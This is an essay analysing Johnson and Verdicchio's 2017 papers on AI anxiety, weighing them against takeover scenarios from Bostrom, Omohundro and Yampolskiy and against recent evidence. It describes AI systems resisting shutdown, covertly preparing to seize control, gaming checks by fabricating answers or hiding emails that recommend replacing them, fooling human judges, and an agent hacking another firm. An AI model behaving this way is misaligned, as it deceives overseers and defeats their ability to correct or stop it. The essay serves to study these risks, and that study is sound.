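# Johnson and Verdicchio on AI anxiety and "sociotechnical blindness"

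## The two papers and the distinction between a program and an AI system

AI anxiety is the fear that artificial intelligence will get out of human control and do great harm. The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio named this fear in *AI Anxiety* (2017), a short opinion piece, and argued against it more fully in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They argue that we should worry instead about people and their decisions, because a computer program does nothing in the world by itself. People write it, install it somewhere, keep it running and treat its output as meaning something. Johnson and Verdicchio called the habit of ignoring these people and their decisions "sociotechnical blindness".

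Johnson had by then worked on the ethics of computing for more than thirty years. Her *Computer Ethics* (1985) was the first significant textbook on the subject. She taught at the University of Virginia, in a department devoted to engineering and society, until she retired in 2016. Verdicchio earned degrees in computer science and information engineering in Milan and has worked at Bergamo since 2005, according to the University of Bergamo's *Mario Verdicchio Bio*.

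*Reframing AI Discourse*, a sixteen-page research article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, appeared online on 9 January 2017 and in print that December. *AI Anxiety*, a four-page comment in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, appeared online in June 2017 and in print that September.

Johnson and Verdicchio wrote the two pieces for different readers. The article is addressed to AI researchers, who they think are partly to blame for public alarm. Researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computational behaviour, but lay people take the word to mean something beyond human control, and the resulting fear could impede research. In the comment, they reply to the people sounding the alarm.

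The papers also list different numbers of errors. The article has two, confusion about autonomy and sociotechnical blindness. The comment has a third, a mistaken picture of how technology develops, in which writers jump to an endpoint and skip the steps that lead there. This third error overlaps with the second. Johnson and Verdicchio describe it as intertwined with sociotechnical blindness, and in the article they make much the same point under that heading.

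### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The alarm had built up over a few months. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that intelligent machines could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). That December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview that he expected a full artificial intelligence to redesign itself ever faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more measured, predicting in an online question session in January 2015 that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which could be good, and would become a concern a few decades later (Engadget, 2015, *Bill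 Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed this worry at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Johnson and Verdicchio's retelling, an AI gets better at improving itself, secretly devises a plan during a "covert preparation phase", and strikes against humanity once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. By then it has acquired new goals without direction from its designers, and humans are irrelevant, if not enslaved or extinct.

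That retelling omits the start of the scenario, which matters for their argument. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the scenario has four stages and opens with human researchers building a "seed AI". Johnson and Verdicchio begin after the researchers have done their work. Yet Bostrom emphasized that early period. In the Oxford Martin School's (2014) announcement of the book, humanity's one advantage is that "we get to make the first move".

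The phrase about new goals also needs care. Bostrom (2012) had argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost any purpose. Such a machine could therefore become dangerous by finding new means to the purpose it already has.

Two open letters from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI, are also part of the background. The institute announced the first on 11 January 2015 (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Its signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that AI systems do what people want. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute 2015) lists Hawking, Musk and Bostrom among the prominent names, but not Gates. It also lists Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, two AI researchers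 whose scenarios Johnson and Verdicchio criticise. The second letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute 2015), followed on 28 July. Its signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons that operate "beyond meaningful human control".

*AI Anxiety* cites only the weapons letter for its statement that Gates, Musk and Hawking expected AI to get out of control, but that letter is mostly about arms races, black markets and dictators. Press reports confirm that the three men voiced the fear elsewhere.

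The AI researcher Roger Schank had already complained in a blog post that Hawking was afraid of AI without knowing what it was. Johnson and Verdicchio thought replies like this only began to address the confusion. In their view, the confusion came from what people took "AI" to refer to, so they proposed a vocabulary.

### Computational artefacts and AI systems

*Reframing AI Discourse* uses two main terms. A computational artefact is a made thing that works by computation. An AI system is a computational artefact together with the people and social arrangements that make it useful and meaningful.

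Johnson and Verdicchio sort computational artefacts by their contact with the physical world. The simplest is a program, which takes in digital data and puts out digital data. Unlike an algorithm, which a designer can hold in mind or sketch on paper, a program needs a computer to store and run it. Adding sensors produces a second kind of artefact, which can respond to events outside the computer. A thermostat, for instance, turns the temperature of a room into data. A keyboard does not count as a sensor, since a person typing is entering digital data by hand. Adding actuators, moving parts controlled by the program, produces a robot such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. What a robot can do depends on its parts. Wheels take it across a floor, arms let it grasp things, and some actuators are weapons. The classification later helps them distinguish what engineers mean by an autonomous machine from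 the autonomy of a person.

On this scheme, even an armed robot is only an artefact. To explain what an AI system includes beyond the artefact, Johnson and Verdicchio borrow an idea from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and social life shape each other. Wiebe Bijker, a scholar in that field, used the term "sociotechnical ensembles" for combinations of artefacts, human behaviour, social arrangements and meaning. On this view, designing a technology includes deciding which tasks go to people and which go to things. In a heated building, for example, the furnace and the thermostat have different tasks, but somebody chose where to put the controls and somebody sets the temperature. In an office block, a program may set the temperature, but a person sets the program's parameters.

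Johnson and Verdicchio anticipate the objection that people are part of the machine's environment, supplying input as the weather does, and need not be counted as part of the system. They answer with the case of a drone programmed to select targets and fire. Military personnel decide when and under what conditions to launch the drone, give it its first instructions, monitor it, and decide whether to call it back. Even if engineers also program its return to base, a person still decides to launch it. A strike by the drone is also an act of war because governments regard it as one.

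The last point is the strongest. Launching and instructing a drone could count as input, though of a rather special kind. But the strike's status as an act of war is not input, because the drone would run the same computations even if no government considered it one. An account limited to the machine's inputs and outputs therefore leaves that status out. Similarly, even a perfectly designed program for a new currency creates no money until networks of people accept certain states of their computers as having value.

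In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a program from an AI system by comparing a trading program with the stock exchange in which it runs. On its own, the program is lines of code that compute but have no effect on anything. Inside an exchange, its output becomes a bid for shares. This depends on human behaviour, because people had to put the program there and have to recognise what it does as buying and selling.

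They then use the comparison against Bostrom. They write that supposing a future AI could carry on without human beings is like imagining a world stock exchange run by trading bots that keep operating when nobody wants to make money any more and the stocks no longer represent real companies.

The image is effective, but it conflates what the bots' activity means with whether the machines keep running. If all the investors and companies vanished, the bots might well go on exchanging messages until the electricity or something else they needed ran out. But they would at once cease to be trading shares, because a share is a claim on a company and a sale is a transfer that people recognise. For a stock exchange, this loss of meaning is what matters, because an exchange is only what people make of it. A program's physical effects don't depend on people in this way. A furnace that a program has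 switched on, another of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples, heats the building whether or not anyone is there to recognise it as heating.

### Sociotechnical blindness

Johnson and Verdicchio define sociotechnical blindness slightly differently in the two papers. *Reframing AI Discourse* defines it as a failure to see the people who take part in making AI systems and the decisions they have to make along the way. *AI Anxiety* defines it as "blindness to the human contexts in which programs are used". People with this blindness overlook those who create, deploy and maintain programs and assign meaning to what the programs do. They fail to see that AI "always and only operates in combination with people and social institutions".

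The article's wording is mainly about where AI systems come from. Before any futuristic AI can exist, people will have to decide which research to fund, what hardware to build, what parameters to write into programs, and in which settings to use the results. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the nature of computation alone does not make any future development inevitable. The comment's wording adds that once the system exists, it still needs people to keep it working and to give its operations a meaning. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a clock needs someone to make and wind it, but it then runs without anyone present.

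Johnson and Verdicchio are plainly right that AI systems are the product of human intervention, and hardly anyone disagrees. They write that sociotechnical blindness allows AI researchers to believe otherwise, but they quote no researcher who says this. They do find writers who leave the builders out of the story. This is a fault of emphasis, but it can matter a good deal, because a reader who hears only about what "AI will do" has no reason to ask who is paying for it. The charge is weak against Bostrom, whose scenario starts with researchers and reserves the first move for humans. In their discussion of responsibility, Johnson and Verdicchio take up the further question of whether having built a machine means being able to control it.

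The claim about dependence does conflict with Bostrom's scenario. Johnson and Verdicchio object that a machine that wiped out humanity would have nobody to maintain the physical and social infrastructure it runs on. This is a real difficulty for any scenario in which the AI strikes early, but Bostrom's machine prepares first. *Superintelligence 8* lists several abilities for an AI seeking control, including hacking (to steal hardware, money and infrastructure), technology research and economic productivity. A machine with those abilities might arrange its own upkeep. Whether one could ever exist is a question about engineering and economics, and Johnson and Verdicchio offer no evidence on how long computers will need people to maintain them.

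Their vocabulary cannot settle the matter either. They define an AI system as including people, so by definition no AI system can run without people. A machine that ran unattended would fall outside the term, but it would still be a computational artefact, possibly one with sensors and actuators, and that is what Bostrom's readers fear. The distinction is most useful for describing AI as people use it now, in exchanges, armies and office buildings, where leaving out the human part gives a false account of what is happening.

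### "Follow the humans"

*AI Anxiety* closes by calling fear and trepidation about AI "justified", because people will decide what kind of AI the world gets. Johnson and Verdicchio think the anxiety should be directed at those who invest in AI, those who design it and build it into institutions, and those who decide when it has been tested enough. These people may be tempted into negligence because the benefits of automation look enormous. They may adopt AI whose behaviour nobody has adequately bounded, and Johnson and Verdicchio grant that such AI can go out of human control. Switching it off may be possible, but the more a society has come to depend on it, the more that society will lose by doing so.

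Johnson and Verdicchio have another reason for paying attention to people: they don't all want the same things. Someone will develop AI to serve some interests and not others, so it is always worth asking whose interests it serves. Johnson and Verdicchio propose "follow the humans" for AI, like the saying "follow the money" in politics.

These concessions bring Johnson and Verdicchio closer to the people they criticise than their tone suggests. *Reframing AI Discourse* had argued that public fear was misdirected because humans control the behaviour of the computational artefacts they design. Five months later, they allowed that loss of control was possible and "already quite real for certain systems of today", but they still denied that the cause lay in the machine.

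This is why they prefer the letter on autonomous weapons, which they say "makes much more sense" than expressions of fear about uncontrollable AI. They read it as a warning that a harmful new device might end up in the wrong hands, and so as a warning about human actors. This reading leads them to questions that can be investigated, about who decides which systems to build, how tasks are divided between people and machines, and how people are trained to work with trading systems, self-driving vehicles or drones.

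Much of the Future of Life Institute letter supports this reading. The signatories worried about terrorists, warlords and dictators, and they presented the arms race as something humanity could still choose to avoid. They called the race "virtually inevitable" only if a major military power pushed ahead, which is a decision that people make. But they also defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and they wanted a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, whoever owned them. Hawking and Musk, two of the best-known alarmists, both signed, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre that they advised, so they feared both the machines and the people who might use them.

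## Machine autonomy and the chess-playing robot

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can do a task unsupervised, while philosophers use the word for the freedom that makes people responsible for what they do. Johnson and Verdicchio trace much of the fear of AI to a confusion between these meanings, so they begin by working out what autonomy means for a machine.

### From the prime-number printer to the garden robot

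People build computational artefacts to do tasks for them, so all such artefacts are automatic. Johnson and Verdicchio ask what makes some of them autonomous as well. Running without human help can't be enough, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, even though its designer settled every step in advance by writing the code.

They contrast it with a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. The code contains the criteria for "best", but the purchase also depends on figures the program receives from a server while it is running. If two companies tie, the designers could have the program message its user and wait for a decision. Or they could make the program more autonomous by letting it break the tie itself, for example by taking the company that comes first in the alphabet or by generating a random number.

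An artefact is autonomous in this sense when conditions in its environment determine what it does while it runs, without human intervention. The less help it needs and the more it can do, the more autonomous it is. If a garden sprinkler runs on a timer, its owners must switch it off after heavy rain and turn it on in a drought. A humidity sensor makes both unnecessary. A robot with arms and wheels could go round all the gardens in the area, check the soil in each and fetch water where the plants need it.

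This is a modest notion of autonomy, as two later papers show. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) discusses an imaginary car factory whose robots adapt the design when a part is missing. The factory is autonomous by Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, but what its robots do hardly seems to count as action. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) applies the definition to programs that can decline to make a prediction. If designers add the rule for declining separately from the part that learns, the program is autonomous in predicting but not in declining.

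### How the shared word produces fear

Human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act. Johnson and Verdicchio explain it with a distinction from Immanuel Kant. Leaves turn towards the sun according to a law of nature, whereas a person who keeps a promise acts on an idea of what the law requires. Only beings that can act on such an idea can follow rules in the sense that morality demands. Johnson and Verdicchio are sure that a Roomba lacks this capacity, though they admit that it is "somewhat mysterious".

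Johnson and Verdicchio think fear arises when lay people hear that a machine is autonomous and assume it has free will and interests of its own. People then infer that programming may not be enough to control it and that it may do unpredictable things for its own benefit. This reasoning is sensible enough if one grants that the machine has a will. Johnson and Verdicchio offer no survey or interviews to show that people reason this way, so their account is a plausible guess.

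Some computer scientists would reject such a sharp contrast because they believe human thought is itself a kind of computation. In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio reply that nobody has proved this view or entirely refuted it, and that either way, people would have to decide to treat a computation as comparable to human autonomy. That decision would change how people describe the machine without changing what it does.

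Some autonomy falls between that of the tie-breaking program and that of the promise-keeping person. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose how to reach a goal set by someone else, from strong autonomy, which includes setting one's own goals and values. The dispute over the chess robot is largely about whether weak autonomy is enough to make a machine dangerous.

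### Unpredictability and its limits

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that autonomy makes machines harder to predict. People who hand a task to a machine stop watching it, so they no longer know what input it is getting. For example, the garden robot's owners can guess that it is watering somebody's garden, but not whose garden it is.

Sometimes people also don't know enough about the calculation to predict its result. A typical random number generator applies a complicated formula to the reading of the computer's clock. Even its designer can't foresee the result without knowing the millisecond it started. Other generators use physical randomness. They send particles of light at a half-silvered mirror and record which way each one goes. Quantum mechanics makes each particle's path impossible to predict. Engineers also use chance on purpose. Google researchers trained robotic arms to open a door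 by adding small random changes to the commands and keeping the movements that worked best.

Johnson and Verdicchio identify two limits on this unpredictability. Designers choose what kinds of input a machine can receive, and its hardware and program restrict how it can respond. A Roomba's exact path is unpredictable, but it clearly won't fly or climb the walls. It will also never compute the square root of 2 if its code contains no operation for doing so. They think these limits also apply to machines that learn. A future Roomba with a camera might learn from its owner's complaints to leave Lego on the floor, but it would still be a vacuum cleaner.

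Their hardest case is Tay, a Microsoft bot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users and tweeted them until the company took it offline. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that only the content of the tweets was unpredictable. The bot did not learn to use internet banking, for example. They add that more testing or closer observation might have prevented the slurs. Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*.

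The example supports their claim about limits, but it also shows that limiting a machine's actions makes it safe only if the actions still allowed are safe. The bot could only tweet, and it did harm by tweeting.

### The robot that resists unplugging

The chess robot comes from Steve Omohundro, one of the two AI researchers whose scenarios Johnson and Verdicchio criticise. They quote it from a book chapter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) contains an advance excerpt from that chapter. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it will try to prevent that. If the roboticist keeps trying, it will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It could also use money for chess books and tutors, so it may rob banks.

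Johnson and Verdicchio first object to Omohundro's language. Self-protection is a characteristic of living things. With present technology, anything like it in a robot would come from instructions that people had written, so calling it self-protection is a metaphor. They argue that Omohundro forgets this and expects the robot to behave as a ruthless person would.

Omohundro does invite the complaint by describing events from "the chess robot's point of view" and comparing the robot to a paranoid sociopath. But his argument does not depend on this language. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he derives them from the rule of maximising expected utility. A program following this rule multiplies the score of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest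 total.

Suppose the robot scores one point per win and would win 100 more games if left alone, but there is an even chance that someone will unplug it before the next game. Doing nothing is then worth 50 points on average. If the robot could be certain to block access to the plug in the time it takes to win one game, blocking would be worth 99 points, so the program would choose to block. Staying switched on is only an instrumental goal, which the program pursues because it leads to more wins. The robot has no free will or fear of death.

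The instructions that produce this behaviour need not mention plugs or survival. Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, states that the programmer built no self-protection into the robot. In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) answered the charge of treating machines as human by applying the same logic to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

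The calculation needs a program that can represent the plug, foresee the effect of pulling it and consider blocking it. Omohundro assumes such a program and does not show how to build one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to formalize the argument mathematically because they found it "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". The argument shows what a capable planner would have reason to do, but not whether anyone has built one.

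### "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?"

Johnson and Verdicchio's other objection is that a robot can do only what its hardware and software allow. A chess robot needs only to move pieces on a board. To kill someone with a knife, it would need sensors to locate the victim and her vital organs, an arm that could grasp the knife, and software to control the arm. In *AI Anxiety*, they ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" because robots do not come into existence with such equipment by themselves.

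Johnson and Verdicchio trace the robot's goal to a person in the same way. Even if another machine supplied it, somebody designed that machine, or designed the machine that designed it. A robot can pull a trigger only if the command to do so is somewhere in its memory, and a machine that could act without such a command would be "nothing short of magic".

The point about what a program allows refutes one reading of Omohundro. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a post by the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), makes the point more strongly than Johnson and Verdicchio did. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside the game. More computing power will help it find better moves, but pulling or hiding a plug is not a chess move. The post grants that a military drone taught to play chess might kill its opponent, because killing was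 already among its options.

The remaining case is machines that people build with broad abilities for harmless reasons. An arm that can pick up a bishop may also be able to push away a hand reaching for the plug, even without a weapon. The risk depends on how many things the machine can do and whether its program evaluates them as means to its goal.

Johnson and Verdicchio also weaken their appeal to the programmer by conceding that the command to pull the trigger might have entered the robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning". If programmers had to write every command, they could find out what a robot might do by reading the program. But a robot that can learn commands may acquire some that nobody thought of. The Google engineers chose the arm, the training method and the measure of success, but they did not write out the exact movement that opened the door. Johnson and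 Verdicchio treat separately the question of who is to blame when a robot learns something harmful.

Johnson and Verdicchio also find the scenario misleading because they think Omohundro's robot would require a radically different kind of computing, the possibility of which is "neither probable nor improbable, but simply unknown". Soon afterwards they call such machines impossible with the computing available "today and for the foreseeable future". These statements are consistent if the second applies only to existing methods. But saying that no other methods will be available for the foreseeable future is a forecast, which they can't support if they don't know how likely a breakthrough is. They also don't show that the robot needs a breakthrough. Comparing the scores of possible actions doesn't require one, even if human free will might.

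### The machine told to make people happy

The other scenario comes from Roman Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, in which scientists order a superintelligent machine to "make all people happy". The machine might lobotomize everyone, put them on a daily cocktail of drugs, or surgically fix smiles on their faces. It might even kill everybody, since if there are no people, it is trivially true that all of them are happy.

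Johnson and Verdicchio reply that when an existing machine chooses, it is running a process that somebody programmed. Only a radical breakthrough could turn this into something like human freedom of action. In their view, Yampolskiy has forgotten the difference between such a process and human freedom.

But Yampolskiy's machine does not need such freedom. It follows its order literally and looks for the way that takes the least time or resources. The danger comes from the difference between what people told it to do and what they meant.

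Johnson and Verdicchio raise a better question, whether a machine can use methods people did not predict to reach a goal they set. They answer it by asking what weapons or limbs the machine would have. Yampolskiy's article already contained a case in which limbs were irrelevant. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules and goals to make discoveries. One night it began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then found that it could meet this standard by doing nothing until morning.

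Programs that learn from human feedback have produced similar surprises. Google DeepMind (2020) described one that was supposed to learn a grasping task but instead learned to hover in front of the camera in a way that fooled the person judging it.

These cases are trivial compared with Yampolskiy's scenario, which also assumes that the machine lacks human common sense. Today's language models easily distinguish a request for happiness from a request for lobotomies. They may still fail to act on such distinctions, so common sense does not remove the danger. Yampolskiy later made the same point, arguing that a machine could be very good at reaching its goals without sharing humanity's.

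### Yampolskiy's replies to the sceptics

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections, includes that argument. It lists "sociotechnical blindness" and "AI anxiety" among many dismissive labels, along with "luddite", "paranoid" and "magical thinking", and cites *AI Anxiety* rather than the fuller article. Yampolskiy does not discuss Johnson and Verdicchio's reasoning or reply to them by name, but two of his answers are relevant to it.

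Yampolskiy considers the objection that a machine will want to preserve itself only if someone programs it to. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that evolution gave humans such drives and that engineers have no reason to give them to machines. LeCun added that engineers talented enough to build so effective a robot would have to be very careless to leave out the obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy answers in one sentence, citing Omohundro, that research shows such drives arising for economic and game-theoretic reasons. This would not persuade Johnson and Verdicchio, who dispute Omohundro's reasoning. Yampolskiy also does not answer the point about safeguards. Omohundro had seen no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

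The other answer, to the objection that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone, is much stronger. Yampolskiy replies that internet access is enough, since a program could hire people, spend digital currency or operate devices connected to the network. Johnson and Verdicchio looked for danger in guns and mechanical arms, and so missed the harm a program could do through an ordinary office computer.

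A language model with general access to a computer is not limited in the way a Roomba is, because it can write and run new programs. If it has no operation for computing the square root of 2, it can write one in a line of code. It can also open a bank's website, which Johnson and Verdicchio gave as an example of something the Twitter bot could not learn to do. Passwords and permissions still restrict it, and people decide how strict these should be. But unlike with a vacuum cleaner, nobody can tell from the hardware what such a model will never do.

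### What reasoning models do with a badly set goal

Researchers can now test directly whether machines reach given goals in unintended ways, a behaviour they call specification gaming. Bondarenko and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy chess setting in 2025. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested leading models, most from 2025, in eight settings.

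In one setting, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model had information that a simple check would look only for an answer to every task in the right format. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model made up an answer that passed the check and did not mention the empty file. In another setting, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Every leading model gamed at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest overall rate of gaming, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest.

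Training seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after training that used rewards to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the trained version gamed more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit the loophole brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting, but had much less effect in programming tasks where one of the tests was wrong.

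So machines do reach people's goals in ways those people did not want, and they do not need free will to do it. The models also stayed within limits, as Johnson and Verdicchio would expect, since the set-up allowed both typing an answer and recording a sale. However, the researchers had planted the loopholes, so the rates do not measure how often models behave like this in ordinary use.

In the setting closest to Omohundro's, the model was an assistant that sorted a user's email. One message, from a colleague, recommended replacing the model with a better assistant. The researchers measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about replacing the user's Slack assistant. Gaming was less common here, on average, than in the sales setting, and hiding an email is much less serious than attacking a roboticist. The study did not cover long programming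 projects or tasks in which a model operates a computer as a person would, which give it far more ways to pursue a goal.

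## Whether human decisions mean human control

Johnson and Verdicchio answer every frightening scenario by saying that people would have had to bring it about. In *AI Anxiety*, they generalize this answer into an argument about how technology develops.

### The argument from technological development

Johnson and Verdicchio start from the premise that every path from present AI to superintelligence involves human decisions. They accept that as the machines improve, these decisions will become more distant from what the machines do, but people will still have made them at some point. From this they infer that no outcome is inevitable and that we should be anxious about the people who decide.

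The premise is true, and "not inevitable" follows from it. If an outcome depends on choices that people could have made differently, computation alone doesn't cause it. But few people who fear AI think it does. They think that people, being as they are, will probably build something dangerous. A traffic jam also depends on human decisions, since every driver in it decided to set out, but no driver wanted the jam or can end it.

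An outcome can depend on people's decisions without being under their control. If we know that it will depend on their decisions, we know whom to persuade or regulate beforehand, but those people may not foresee the outcome, agree on it or be able to stop it. A single decision made years earlier would be enough for the outcome to depend on human decisions.

Even a leading AI company can fail to foresee what its systems will do. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, and surprised OpenAI's officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The next month OpenAI said it would slow its development of models while it overhauled its research and training systems. People decided to build and test the agent, and later to slow development, but they made the earlier decisions without knowing what the agent would do.

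Johnson and Verdicchio ask whom AI will serve because people's interests conflict. These conflicts can also hinder an agreement to stop, since someone who wants to stop may see no point in doing so while rivals carry on.

Johnson and Verdicchio concede that badly bounded AI can escape control and that switching it off becomes more disruptive as people depend on it more. People might therefore have a working off switch but depend on the AI too much to use it.

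After this concession, it is hard to say how far Johnson and Verdicchio still differ from Bostrom. Both sides think loss of control is possible, and both want people to act before it happens. They still disagree about whether to look for the danger in what a capable machine with the wrong goal would do, as Bostrom does, or in the decisions of whoever released it. The two approaches are compatible. Johnson and Verdicchio want us to watch the people who decide when AI has been tested enough, and those people need to know what to test for. Scenarios like Omohundro's, despite their faults, are attempts to work that out.

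In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so we can work on the failings and largely ignore scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter, and that the argument becomes trivial if its defenders trace every harm back through earlier decisions until they find a human failing. Johnson and Verdicchio run this risk when they write that one can always trace a robot's goal to some designer's choice. This is true of every robot, so it doesn't help us tell safe robots from dangerous ones.

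### Checkpoints and competition

Johnson and Verdicchio do not claim that people will decide well. Some other sceptics are more optimistic. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reconstruct these sceptics' reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-writers argued in the magazine *Noema* that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and so would have reason to preserve them until the whole economy ran without human labour. In 2016 Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Before a catastrophe, then, people would have to build the machine, give up control of the resources it needs,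 automate the economy, let it get hold of terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each of these steps.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would help much. By definition, it would outperform humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply depends largely on that definition. People might well catch a machine that was better than them at some of these things and worse at others, so the later checkpoints could still be useful against machines that fall short of superintelligence.

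They find more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, but this too assumes that people would recognise they were about to build something dangerous and would cooperate to stop everyone from building it. The danger is hard to recognise because new abilities have appeared unexpectedly in leading models and developers understand little of how their models work. Cooperation is hard because companies competing for profit have a motive to play down the risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading lab joined the pause and more powerful models followed.

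OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 shows that a company can hold back on its own. But OpenAI did so only after something had gone wrong, and its competitors did not have to follow.

The call for a pause also shows that many people who fear AI believe in checkpoints, since a pause is only worth asking for if someone can make it. They doubt that companies and governments will use the checkpoints in time. Johnson and Verdicchio want people to ask this kind of question about institutions and incentives, though they say little about competition in their two 2017 papers.

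### When institutions need people less

Johnson and Verdicchio accuse writers about superintelligence of leaving out people and institutions. That accusation does not apply to *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), which presents an existential risk that starts from institutions and requires no sudden leap in AI capabilities.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other, which they think is easy to miss, is that these institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and wages turn workers into customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who might refuse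 an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that insists on human oversight will then lose business to firms that don't, so its managers have a reason to hand over decisions even if they would prefer that nobody did. Governments face the same pressure from rival governments. As wages disappear, states come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that have gained from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

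In the milder version of this future, people become richer but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the extreme version, they can't afford food or energy because machines make more profitable use of the land and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, even if no machine plans a takeover.

The scenario is a good test of Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that AI always operates with people. People would be involved throughout, or nearly so. Shareholders would own the companies, and ministers would sign laws that AI had drafted. The claim would therefore be true, but it would not be reassuring. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people are protected because institutions need them, and an institution does not need a minister who signs whatever the model recommends. Johnson and Verdicchio make dependence on people part of the definition of an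 AI system, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a fact about present technology that competition could change.

Jedlička (2026), a critic whose thinking is closer to Johnson and Verdicchio's, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and none leads people to push back. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

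Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that people could try to protect their economic power through the state, but that the companies replacing them would be using their own money to influence it too. Resistance would therefore probably be difficult, but it could still happen, and Jedlička is right that workers and voters may fight back long before they lose their leverage. This makes the future less predictable without making it safe, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict.

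### How much AI research people still control

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a mechanism and some historical parallels. AI research is a good place to check whether any institution is actually coming to need people less, because Johnson and Verdicchio list the choice of research among the decisions that humans will have to make.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 (METR 2026). The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

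By November, METR was looking at how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the work Anthropic now delegates. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. Anyone who takes the advice to "follow the humans" will run into this obstacle, because the people making the decisions compete with one another and have reason to keep those decisions secret.

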